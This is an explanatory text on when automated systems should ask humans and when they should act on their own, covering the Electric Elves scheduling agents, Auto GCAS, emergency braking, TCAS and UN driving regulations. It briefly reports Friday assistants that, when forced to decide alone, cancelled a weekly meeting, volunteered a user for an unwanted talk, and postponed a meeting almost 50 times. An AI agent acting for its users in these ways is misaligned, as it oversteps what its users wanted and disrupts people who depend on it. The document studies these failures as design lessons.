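A plan can have more steps than a single question with a single time-out. Scerri and colleagues call these longer plans transfer-of-control strategies and write them in a short notation. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself. D stands for an action that gains time but has a drawback, such as telling everyone that a meeting will start late. HDA therefore means asking the human, gaining time if no answer comes, and then deciding alone. For a car, D would mostly mean slowing down while it waits.

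They also show that the agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some moment, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the amount by which the person's decision would beat its own. If the loss per second and the chance of an answer per second both stay constant, neither side of the waiting rule's inequality changes over time, so an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely.

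Giving a person extra time to answer is most useful when the chance that they will answer is neither very high nor very low. The extra time is unnecessary if they answer promptly and wasted if they never answer. The best number of delays depends on response times and losses, and any number can be best for some combination of the two.

The theory came out of a failure in the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California. Each researcher on the project had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, found presenters and ordered lunch. The first version learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday decided for itself.

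This helped but produced new mistakes. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

In the model, a fixed time-out works well if the agent's decision is nearly as good as the person's, and badly if the person's is ten times better. The effect of a fixed time-out also depends on the situation, because users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk.

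The replacement used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of choices under uncertainty. For each meeting it assigned a best action to each of 2,800 combinations of time, place and previous moves. Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of some simple strategies with their formula:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
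|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses are enormous because the model's penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The last row is more useful. It shows that when the user is hard to reach and many people are waiting, asking adds nothing and postponing the meeting halves the value.

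Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it handled nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes alone. It did not repeat any of the serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

The system was in real use for months, which is rare in this field, but its users included its designers, and nobody compared the old and new versions under the same conditions. Some users also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

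To see whether longer strategies matter elsewhere, the group generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When delay did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable person and wait. When delay did great harm, the best plan usually gave that person a brief chance to decide and then took the decision back. Long sequences of transfers were best when the harm from delay was between these extremes. Delay does great harm in a car emergency, which is a reason to expect a simple plan with one question and one time-out, or no question at all.

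### People who may be wrong, and clocks that run continuously

Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user who answers is right. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, in *RIAACT*, dropped that assumption for emergencies such as large fires, in which a human commander sees the whole city but not what each fire engine faces. If the human and the agents disagree, their system also lets them either spend time resolving the disagreement or carry out the decision as it stands.

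The planner in *RIAACT* also computes the value of each move as a continuous function of the time left. Earlier planners divided time into steps, but coarse steps can skip the moment when a move is still worthwhile, and very fine steps create too many states to calculate.

In one example, the human takes about 3 s to make a decision, which saves 6.75 buildings on average, while the agents take half a second and save 5.5. A human who has control should keep it as long as more than 3.6 s remain. With less time, the agents should take over despite their worse decisions, because the human would probably finish too late. The agents should argue with the human about one of their own decisions only if at least 14.8 s remain, since settling a disagreement takes about 9 s and sometimes far longer.

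Schurr and colleagues tested these policies in a disaster simulator with six fire engines and an 8.7 s deadline. Their policy saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, but remained statistically significant when they took 12 s on average. A program simulated the human, with response times drawn from a bell curve, so the experiments tested the planning but not whether a real commander could resolve a disagreement with the software in nine seconds.

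An inattentive person also can't always take control immediately. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, by Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, includes the person's level of attention in the plan. Attention can rise only one level at a time, and the person can take control only at the highest level, whereas the machine can take control back immediately. The machine therefore has to ask for attention before it needs help. In the demonstration, a small robot crossing a grid with cluttered areas asked for an operator's attention over Wi-Fi, and the operator could ignore the request. A car with this kind of plan might tell the driver to look up when it detects roadworks signs on a motorway, and ask for a decision later.

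### Warning the driver or acting for the driver

The waiting formula assumes that the machine can ask a question and carry out the reply. A driver who receives a warning has to perform the manoeuvre as well as decide on it, which is why automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning does in the formulas of Inagaki and Sheridan. Whether braking is better overall depends on how much time the driver has and how much harm a false alarm does.

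Put a distracted human driver in each of the two scenes, and let the computer recognise 95% of dangerous situations and 99% of inactive drivers. Suppose also that a warning works whenever the driver responds within the time budget, as 15% do in town and 89% on the motorway. For illustration, let there be 10,000 safe situations for every dangerous one, and let the computer misread one safe situation in a thousand. For every 100 dangerous situations, these are the results:

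| | Town, 1.6 s | Motorway, 5.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that braking prevents | 94 | 94 |
| Accidents that a warning prevents | 14 | 84 |
| False alarms, with either system | 990 | 990 |
| Braking does more good if one false braking does less than this share of an accident's harm | 1/12 | 1/97 |

False alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one because dangerous situations are so rare, even though the computer is right about 99.9% of safe situations. In town, braking is still the better choice unless a false braking is quite harmful. On the motorway, a warning prevents nearly as many accidents as braking does, and a few rear-end collisions from false braking could cancel braking's advantage. The table assigns no harm to false warnings, which makes warning look better than it is, because drivers who hear too many false warnings stop heeding them.

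Inagaki and Sheridan also analyse the opposite error, in which the driver does something dangerous. For example, a driver may be about to change lanes without seeing a faster car coming from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel harder to turn ("soft protection"), or temporarily ignore the steering input ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents an accident whenever the computer recognises both the driver's intention and the danger. A warning or soft protection works only if the driver also gives up the manoeuvre.

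If the computer is wrong and the lane is free, hard protection prevents a legitimate lane change, while soft protection only makes it take more effort. These mistakes may be hard to reduce, because engineers prefer false alarms to missed dangers and no single alarm threshold suits all drivers. The computer can also wrongly infer that the driver wants to change lanes. It has to guess this intention early, for example from glances at the side mirror, which is much harder than detecting whether a foot is on the brake. After such an error, a warning is annoying, but a driver who is not turning the wheel will not notice that it has become stiffer.

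Inagaki and two co-workers compared the options in a driving simulator whose computer made no errors. Warnings often failed because drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do and resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The drivers never experienced false braking, so they may not accept automatic braking from a less reliable system.

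### Who has the last word

These calculations conflict with an old principle of cockpit design, that people must keep final authority over their machines. *Human-centered aircraft automation*, a NASA report (Billings, 1991), proposed guidelines for making automation a useful tool for pilots "without compromising human authority". *HindSight* (2014), a magazine on air traffic safety, applies the same reasoning to controllers, who must remain in command because they are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. To be in command, they must be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to be predictable.

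Similarly, the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki and Sheridan cite, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Taken literally, this rule would forbid a car from braking when its driver has failed to.

They reply that authority is useless to a person who lacks the time to exercise it. If the human must always be in control, the car has to let an accident happen whenever the driver is too slow. They also doubt that it is wise to blame an operator who had almost no time to act, merely because that operator formally had full authority. A standards report on aviation listed by GlobalSpec goes further, suggesting that relying on people to take over when automation fails may be "a flawed principle" and that the aviation system should adapt to aircraft without a human in command.

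Defenders of human authority can answer that the probabilities in the analysis are never known this well. Inagaki and Sheridan multiply them, assuming that the computer's two checks fail independently, but one bad sensor can mislead several functions at once, as it did on the 737 MAX. People also can't correct a decision they don't know the machine has made, and HindSight reports that Billings had come across automated systems that limited controllers' authority without making this obvious.

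The law adds a further difficulty. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's objection that under US rules the pilot in command remains legally responsible for the flight, however much of it a machine controls. This applies even to a pilot on the ground. A designer who gives the machine authority to act therefore leaves the pilot legally responsible for what it does.

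The two positions differ less than they seem to. Inagaki and Sheridan want the machine to be able to take control and the person to be able to take it back, as in soft protection. Electric Elves let people reserve authority for particular situations, and some users forbade their assistants from acting alone at certain times. Reserving authority works when people can decide beforehand which choices to keep, so it suits scheduling meetings better than handling emergencies.

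People also need time to use their right to take control back. The Lion Air crew had about six minutes, so a simple and obvious way to switch off the software could have helped them. False emergency braking is over much sooner. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 1.7 s, and in the illustrative distribution only about a fifth of drivers would respond by then.

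## Taking over at the last moment: cars and aircraft that act without asking

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its driver has failed to, and the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system pulls the jet out of a dive. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, gives the crew an order but on most aircraft leaves the flying to them. All of these systems step in during the last seconds before a collision. They have to act early enough to prevent it, but not so early that people ignore them or switch them off.

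### Automatic emergency braking

An emergency braking system monitors the road with a camera, a radar or both. It acts when the time to collision, or the braking needed to avoid a collision, crosses a threshold. Designers usually set several thresholds, so that the car first warns the driver, then brakes partly, and brakes fully only if the danger persists. The stages are ordered by how much harm a false alarm would do, from least to most.

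Partial braking also gains time. Suppose the town car has a distracted human driver and starts braking at 4 m/s² when it is 1.5 s from the obstacle. Ignoring sensor and brake delays, it can wait about 1.7 s before braking fully, compared with 0.6 s if it did nothing at first. This gives the computer about one more second to check the obstacle. If the computer finds after one second that the obstacle is a shadow, the car has slowed by 14 km/h, compared with 29 km/h under full braking.

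In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued FMVSS 127, a standard that requires new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) to have forward collision warning and automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

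Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking standard. The agency's reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected a pedestrian test but rejected most of the other requests. An industry group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month.

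On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years. Large manufacturers would have to comply by 1 September 2031 instead of 2029, and small-volume manufacturers by 1 September 2032 instead of 2030, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Despite the headline, the earlier dates stand until the agency adopts the proposal. NHTSA's reason for the delay is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found weaknesses at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

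NHTSA forecast in 2024 that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, measured the effect of earlier, weaker systems by comparing police-reported crashes of cars with and without them. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars that also braked did so 50% less often. Adding braking prevented more crashes than warning alone, as the formulas of Inagaki and Sheridan predict, but the reduction was well short of the 94% in the earlier illustration, which assumed a computer that recognises nearly every danger and always brakes in time.

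False braking is harder to count because it seldom appears in crash records when nobody is hit. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane. The investigation was still open in late November 2026, according to *NHTSA*, a report in the truckers' magazine Land Line. Truckers have also told regulators about brakes that reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a curve. These complaints can't be used to calculate a rate of false braking because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

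The head of the industry group that sued said the standard would "endlessly" frustrate drivers. NHTSA has asked for evidence on this and might reconsider parts of the requirement if unexpected braking proves dangerous, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Often the pilot has become disoriented or passed out under high acceleration. The US Air Force first tried warnings, but Air Force Magazine reports that engineers fitted six different warning systems over the years and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and many conscious pilots ignored the systems or switched them off because the warnings came too early.

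The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in September 2014. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the computer scans the part of the map ahead of the jet, groups the points into distance bands and keeps the highest point in each to form a silhouette of the ground.

The computer then predicts a recovery. Skoog's slides on the project he managed for NASA, *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, divide the prediction into a short delay, a manoeuvre in which the jet rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and a straight climb. The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and thrust. As long as the predicted path clears the silhouette, with some allowance for uncertainty, the system does nothing, however steep the dive. When the path is about to touch the silhouette, the computer flies the recovery.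 The system therefore constantly recalculates the last safe moment and acts close to it.

A fixed trigger altitude would not work nearly as well. A jet diving at 200 m/s and pulling up at 5 g loses about 140 m of altitude in a 30° dive and about 510 m in a 60° dive. A trigger at 300 m would therefore act earlier than necessary in the shallow dive and too late to prevent a crash in the steep one. The F-22 nevertheless uses a preset altitude, because its program office kept the automatic recovery but left out the terrain scan.

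#### Waiting until a pilot would have acted

To find out how early an automatic pull-up would feel like interference, the designers had pilots fly towards the ground at many angles and start their own recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "nuisance budget" for the interval between the point where a pull-up stops being a nuisance and the point where the hardest possible pull-up just clears the ground.

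Engineers measure this interval as available reaction time, which is how much longer someone could delay the recovery and still survive. Pilots did not like to go below about 1.5 s. The system acts when 0.25 to 0.8 s remain. An alert pilot will have pulled up by then, so the computer can treat the lack of a pull-up as a sign that something is wrong with the pilot, and it doesn't have to ask. The time left is also too short for the pilot to recover unaided, so the computer takes little away from the pilot by acting.

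The test crews approached these limits in steps. They simulated each run first, began with at least 4 s of available reaction time, and then reduced it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 s while aiming at a real peak. A control room on the ground could call off the run. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours.

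#### Why saving the aircraft comes last

Auto GCAS's highest-priority requirement is to do no harm, so it may manoeuvre only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. The second is not to impede the pilot, and preventing collisions comes third. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing if it cannot be sure that the danger is real or that its manoeuvre will help.

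This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose one design would prevent 98% of crashes but interrupts so many flights that pilots use it only 60% of the time, while another would prevent 90% and stays on. The first would prevent 59% of crashes overall and the second 90%. The F-16's system gave up less protection than the second design, since its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record.

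Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. The pilots mentioned its reliability, the familiar 5 g pull-up and a pair of arrows on the display that move together as the system gets closer to acting, but they cared most that it avoided false alarms. The pilots were based where the system was tested, and Skoog co-wrote the study, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasm. The study also describes the risk that pilots who trust the system too much will fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool.

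Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, and they probably differ because one is older. Counting a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That is easy for an unconscious student pilot whose jet pulled up automatically, but harder for the first pilot on the list. The system started that recovery, then the pilot joined in, pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone.

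Other air forces are adopting the collision avoidance system. After Taiwan lost an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026, lawmakers pressed the air force to speed up its plans. The air force intends to have the system on all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

#### Gentler aircraft

Light aircraft also fly into hills, even with terrain warnings on board. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), studied how to certify an automatic system for them. The difficulty is that civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. In the 30° dive described above, a 2 g recovery loses about 550 m instead of 140 m, so the aircraft has to begin it roughly 4 s sooner. Light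 aircraft fly much more slowly, but they too would have to start a gentle recovery early, which pilots object to.

LeClair and colleagues flew 53 test flights with an experimental version, which produced few nuisance interventions. Their data suggest that the g needed falls if the computer can choose among several escape paths, such as a turn away from the hill. On this limited evidence, they consider it acceptable for the system to act with 4 to 10 s of reaction time left, several times the F-16's figure, if the pilot is disoriented and unaware of the danger. Test crews rate a dive as routine above 8 s and as high risk below 2.5 s, and require a trusted automatic recovery below 1.5 s.

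The report also proposes that such a system is good enough if, at the moment it takes over, it is more likely than an average pilot to clear the terrain. Regulators normally refuse to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal failure, but LeClair and colleagues argue that this rule assumes a normal flight, whereas the system acts only when a crash is already likely. They would accept a small number of new accidents if the system prevented many more old ones. For example, if 100 crashes would have happened without the system, and with it 5 still happen and it causes 1 more, the risk ratio is 6 in 100, or 0.06. They still want the system to create a danger less often than it fails to remove one, in keeping with "do no harm".

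### Collision warnings between airliners

TCAS works out the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft by querying their transponders, the radios that identify them. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, called tau. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the crew find the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent.

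According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, the threshold for a resolution advisory ranges from 15 s near the ground to 35 s at cruising altitude. Two airliners flying head-on at 250 m/s each are 17.5 km apart 35 s before they would meet. The thresholds are shorter near the ground because aircraft normally fly closer together there, and longer thresholds would produce constant alerts.

Tau alone would miss a slow approach. If two aircraft are one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots, tau is three minutes, but a small turn by either could bring them together within seconds. TCAS therefore also alerts when the distance falls below a minimum, which ranges from 0.2 nautical miles near the ground to 1.1 at cruising altitude. It also checks whether the aircraft are close in altitude or soon will be.

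The altitude check explains many of the advisories that crews regard as unnecessary. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is 1,500 feet below another. TCAS projects that they will be at the same altitude in 30 s. The climbing crew may intend to stop 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, as the controller instructed, but TCAS doesn't have that information. Controllers and TCAS also use different distances, as the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* points out, so an advisory doesn't mean that the controller has made a mistake.

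#### Five seconds for the crew

The design assumes that pilots respond to a resolution advisory within 5 s. Suppose the response is a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and that reaching that rate uses up about another 1.5 s. These are the heights one aircraft would gain by the closest approach:

| Crew responds after | Advisory 35 s ahead | Advisory 15 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 840 feet | 340 feet |
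| 5 s | 710 feet | 210 feet |
| 10 s | 590 feet | 90 feet |

If the other aircraft descends at the same rate, the separation doubles. At cruising altitude, a crew that responds slowly still gains plenty of height. Near the ground, a 5 s delay loses more than a third of the height gain, and a 10 s delay loses almost three quarters. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that delay, or reluctance to leave the altitude a controller has assigned, can cancel the protection.

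Crews normally fly the manoeuvre themselves because they have time to, unlike an F-16 pilot in the last second of a dive. There is also a legal reason, since the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) states that the system doesn't change the crew's responsibility or authority. A third reason is that a person can in principle catch a bad advisory, which TCAS may give if another aircraft's transponder sends the wrong altitude. This reason is weak in practice, because a crew with 5 s to respond will seldom be able to tell that the altitude is wrong.

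Some crews have misunderstood correct advisories. Version 7.0 of TCAS used the words "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to ask for a slower climb or descent, but in many recorded cases pilots climbed or descended faster. The remedy, described in *TCAS II version 7.1*, was to replace the phrase with "Level off, level off".

Newer systems automate more of the response. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory while the pilots monitor it, a feature that EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) calls autopilot/flight director capability. In 2014, the European standards body for aviation equipment published requirements for linking collision avoidance systems to the autopilot, including automatic control of thrust. Uncrewed aircraft need this link when the remote pilot may be too slow. A NASA report defines automated collision avoidance for these aircraft as a response to the advisory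 without any input from the pilot in command. ACAS Xu, a member of the newer ACAS X family, is meant for uncrewed aircraft.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, still gives its advisories to a crew but chooses them differently. TCAS follows fixed rules, while ACAS X treats the encounter as a Markov decision process, the method the Electric Elves assistants used to plan when to ask their users. Its designers weighed the harm of a collision against the nuisance of an alert and computed the best advisory for each situation in advance. The FAA says ACAS Xa improves protection while reducing unwanted advisories, and that crews see no difference in how it works.

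### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two desks, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had ordered. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

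Following either TCAS or the controller would have prevented the collision if everyone had followed the same one. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If the Boeing had stayed level at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev followed the controller, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, since the aircraft collided at roughly 34,900 feet. TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two aircraft, but the controller was not part of that coordination.

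The Tupolev crew had about half a minute to choose between two conflicting orders, and the rules of the time did not make clear enough which took priority. The rules now make this clear. ICAO (2022), the United Nations aviation agency, reminds states that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a resolution advisory. Once a pilot reports one, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path. During the advisory, the automated system's instruction takes priority over the controller's, but a pilot still has to carry it out.

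A rule can't ensure that everyone will follow it, so engineers also changed the software. TCAS can reverse an advisory during an encounter, for instance by telling a descending crew to climb. Version 7.0 sometimes failed to do this when two aircraft moved up or down together and stayed within 100 feet of each other, which can happen when one crew follows a controller instead of TCAS. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a fix was proposed in 2004, after European observations of the problem. Version 7.1 includes the fix.

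### How late, and how early

A machine can act without annoying anyone if an attentive person would already have acted and there is still time for the machine to succeed. The length of this window differs greatly between a fighter jet and a car.

The window is about 1.5 s for the F-16, but for a car it depends on what the driver intends. A driver approaching a stopped van may be about to steer round it, and would find it a nuisance if the car braked first. Moving 2 m sideways at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 1.4 s, so this driver starts to steer about 1.4 s before the collision would otherwise happen. By the earlier formula, the last moment to brake is v/2a before the collision.

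| Vehicle | Attentive person acts | Last start that works | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 in a dive | 1.5 s before the last start | | 1.5 s |
| Car at 50 km/h, dry road | 1.4 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact | 0.5 s |
| Car at 50 km/h, wet road | 1.4 s before impact | 1.7 s before impact | None, 0.3 s short |
| Car at 100 km/h, dry road | 1.4 s before impact | 1.7 s before impact | None, 0.3 s short |
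| Car at 100 km/h, wet road | 1.4 s before impact | 3.5 s before impact | None, 2.1 s short |

The car figures leave out sensor and brake delays, which leave even less time to act. At town speeds on a dry road, a car can wait as the F-16 does and still brake in time. At motorway speeds, a car that waits until a good driver would have steered can no longer stop in time, so it must either brake when some drivers were about to steer or only make the crash less severe. This supports the carmakers' complaint about full avoidance at 100 km/h. But most drivers who close in on a stopped vehicle at that speed are not about to swerve, and a car can look for signs that they are, such as an indicator or a turn of the wheel. NHTSA's request for data on unexpected braking matters because whether braking early is worthwhile depends on how often the car mistakes one kind of driver for the other.

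The F-16 has a wide window partly because it can pull 5 g to recover, so it can wait longer than a jet that can pull only 2, and partly because the ground doesn't move. Keeping two fighters from colliding in training is harder because both are moving. The Air Force's companion system for this chooses among nine manoeuvres and coordinates between the jets by radio. Engineers had to ensure that it would not steer a jet into the ground, and that the ground system would not steer one into another aircraft.

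TCAS acts much earlier than either. Suppose two aircraft need 300 feet of vertical separation, and one climbs while the other descends, each at 1,500 feet per minute. If both crews respond after 5 s, the advisory must come about 13 s before the closest approach. If autopilots respond at once, it can come about 8 s before. Designers could use the 5 s saved to issue advisories later, and so issue fewer unwanted ones. But some airliners lack the automatic feature, and an advisory has to come early enough for the slower crew.

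## Setting time-outs, warnings and overrides

Carmakers have to give drivers more time to respond than the 5 s TCAS allows pilots, because drivers have no special training and may be watching a film when the alert sounds.

### Working back to the time-out

To set the time-out, the designer first finds the last moment when the car can safely start the fallback it will actually use. On the motorway, that fallback is braking in its lane at 4 m/s². The designer then takes the time left until that moment and subtracts the sensing and actuation delays, a safety margin and, if the car consults a remote helper, the link delay in both directions. The time-out must be no longer than the remainder.

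The designer then compares the longest wait with a high percentile of response time, such as the 6.1 s within which 95% of drivers answer in the illustrative distribution. If the longest wait is greater, the designer can set the time-out anywhere between the two, and an earlier time-out keeps more road in reserve. If the longest wait is shorter, the car has to ask earlier, slow down while it waits, or act without asking.

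The town car should brake without waiting for the driver. Even if it slows at 2 m/s² from the start, only half of the drivers would respond before it has to brake fully. It can still sound an alert.

The motorway car has less time to spare. Suppose its designer picks a 10 s wait, a common figure because UN rules use it. The car covers 278 m during the wait, another 14 m during the delays and 96 m while stopping at 4 m/s². It needs 388 m but has only 250 m. At constant speed it would hit the closure after 9.0 s, before the wait ended. The longest wait that lets it stop in time is 5.0 s, which is enough for 89% of drivers.

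Asking earlier is the best remedy where possible. Better sensors would help, and a message from the road operator could warn the car kilometres ahead. Otherwise the car can slow down so that it takes longer to cover the 250 m.

### Slowing down while waiting

Suppose the car slows at a rate a during a wait of τ seconds and then brakes at b. It stops just in time if

vτ − ½aτ² + (v − aτ)²/2b = D,

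where D is the distance left after the 0.5 s allowance, 236 m on the motorway. Solving for τ gives the longest wait:

| Slowing during the wait | Longest wait | Speed when it must brake at 4 m/s² | Drivers who answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 s | 100 km/h | 89% |
| 0.5 m/s² | 6.1 s | 89 km/h | 95% |
| 1 m/s² | 7.8 s | 72 km/h | 98% |
| 1.35 m/s² | 10.0 s | 51 km/h | 99.6% |

Above about 1.6 m/s² there is no deadline at all, because the car stops short of the closure without ever braking harder.

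Slowing at only 0.5 m/s², roughly what a car loses when its driver lifts off the accelerator, is enough to reach the 95% target. If the driver answers after the median 2.7 s, the car will be about 5 km/h slower. At 1 m/s² it will be about 10 km/h slower, which drivers behind will notice but can easily match.

The gain is smaller if the estimates are wrong. If all three motorway measurement errors occur together, slowing at 1 m/s² increases the longest wait from 2.2 to 3.5 s and the share of drivers who answer within it from 34% to 70%. The car would have to slow at 1.7 m/s² to give 95% of drivers enough time with these errors, and slowing does not help if a driver never responds.

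### The ten-second rule

United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. Its 2023 text includes several timers that are easy to misread as one.

The car has to check that the driver is available to respond. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have shown otherwise in the last 30 s. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 s, it must issue a transition demand. The car could therefore keep driving for about 45 s after the driver falls asleep before it issues the demand.

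For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, it must do so as soon as it detects it. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck, so the motorway closure counts as unplanned. The car must also stop any film on its own display when it issues the demand.

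The demand must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. Within 4 s it must become more insistent and include vibration, unless the car is standing still. In the illustrative distribution, 78% of drivers have responded by 4 s. The rest have 1.0 s left if the motorway car keeps its speed, and only 2% of drivers can respond within a second of first noticing an alert. A car with so little time should therefore use its strongest signal from the start.

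If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 s after the demand began. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. The wait is probably meant to give slow drivers more time, since stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous.

The car can act before the 10 s are up in two cases. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a failing brake system, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. When braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid a collision, it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. At constant speed, the motorway car would reach that point after 5.7 s.

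A well-designed car should never get that far. The 10 s limits only the start of the minimal risk manoeuvre, and the car has to keep driving safely during the wait, which includes stopping for a blocked lane. It may also slow down. Here is the motorway scene with slowing at 1 m/s²:

| Time since detection | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Asks the driver to take over, stops the film, begins to slow |
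| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the alert and adds vibration |
| 7.8 s | Orders braking at 4 m/s² for the closed lane |
| 10 s | May start the minimal risk manoeuvre, but is already below 50 km/h |
| About 13 s | Comes to a stop |

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. At that speed, a car that waits 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 210 m before stopping, so the motorway car could have kept its speed for the full 10 s. The limit is now 130 km/h, and at that speed the distance is about 540 m. Above 60 km/h, the regulation also says the system must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

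### Drivers who must keep watching

Most cars that steer themselves today still require the driver to supervise. The rules for them are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which drafts international vehicle rules. The timers in this regulation measure inattention, so they can start with no hazard in sight. These are the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away from the road and never looks back, with the distance a car covers at 100 km/h:

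| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 s | Ask more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 361 m |
| 18 s | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop | 500 m |

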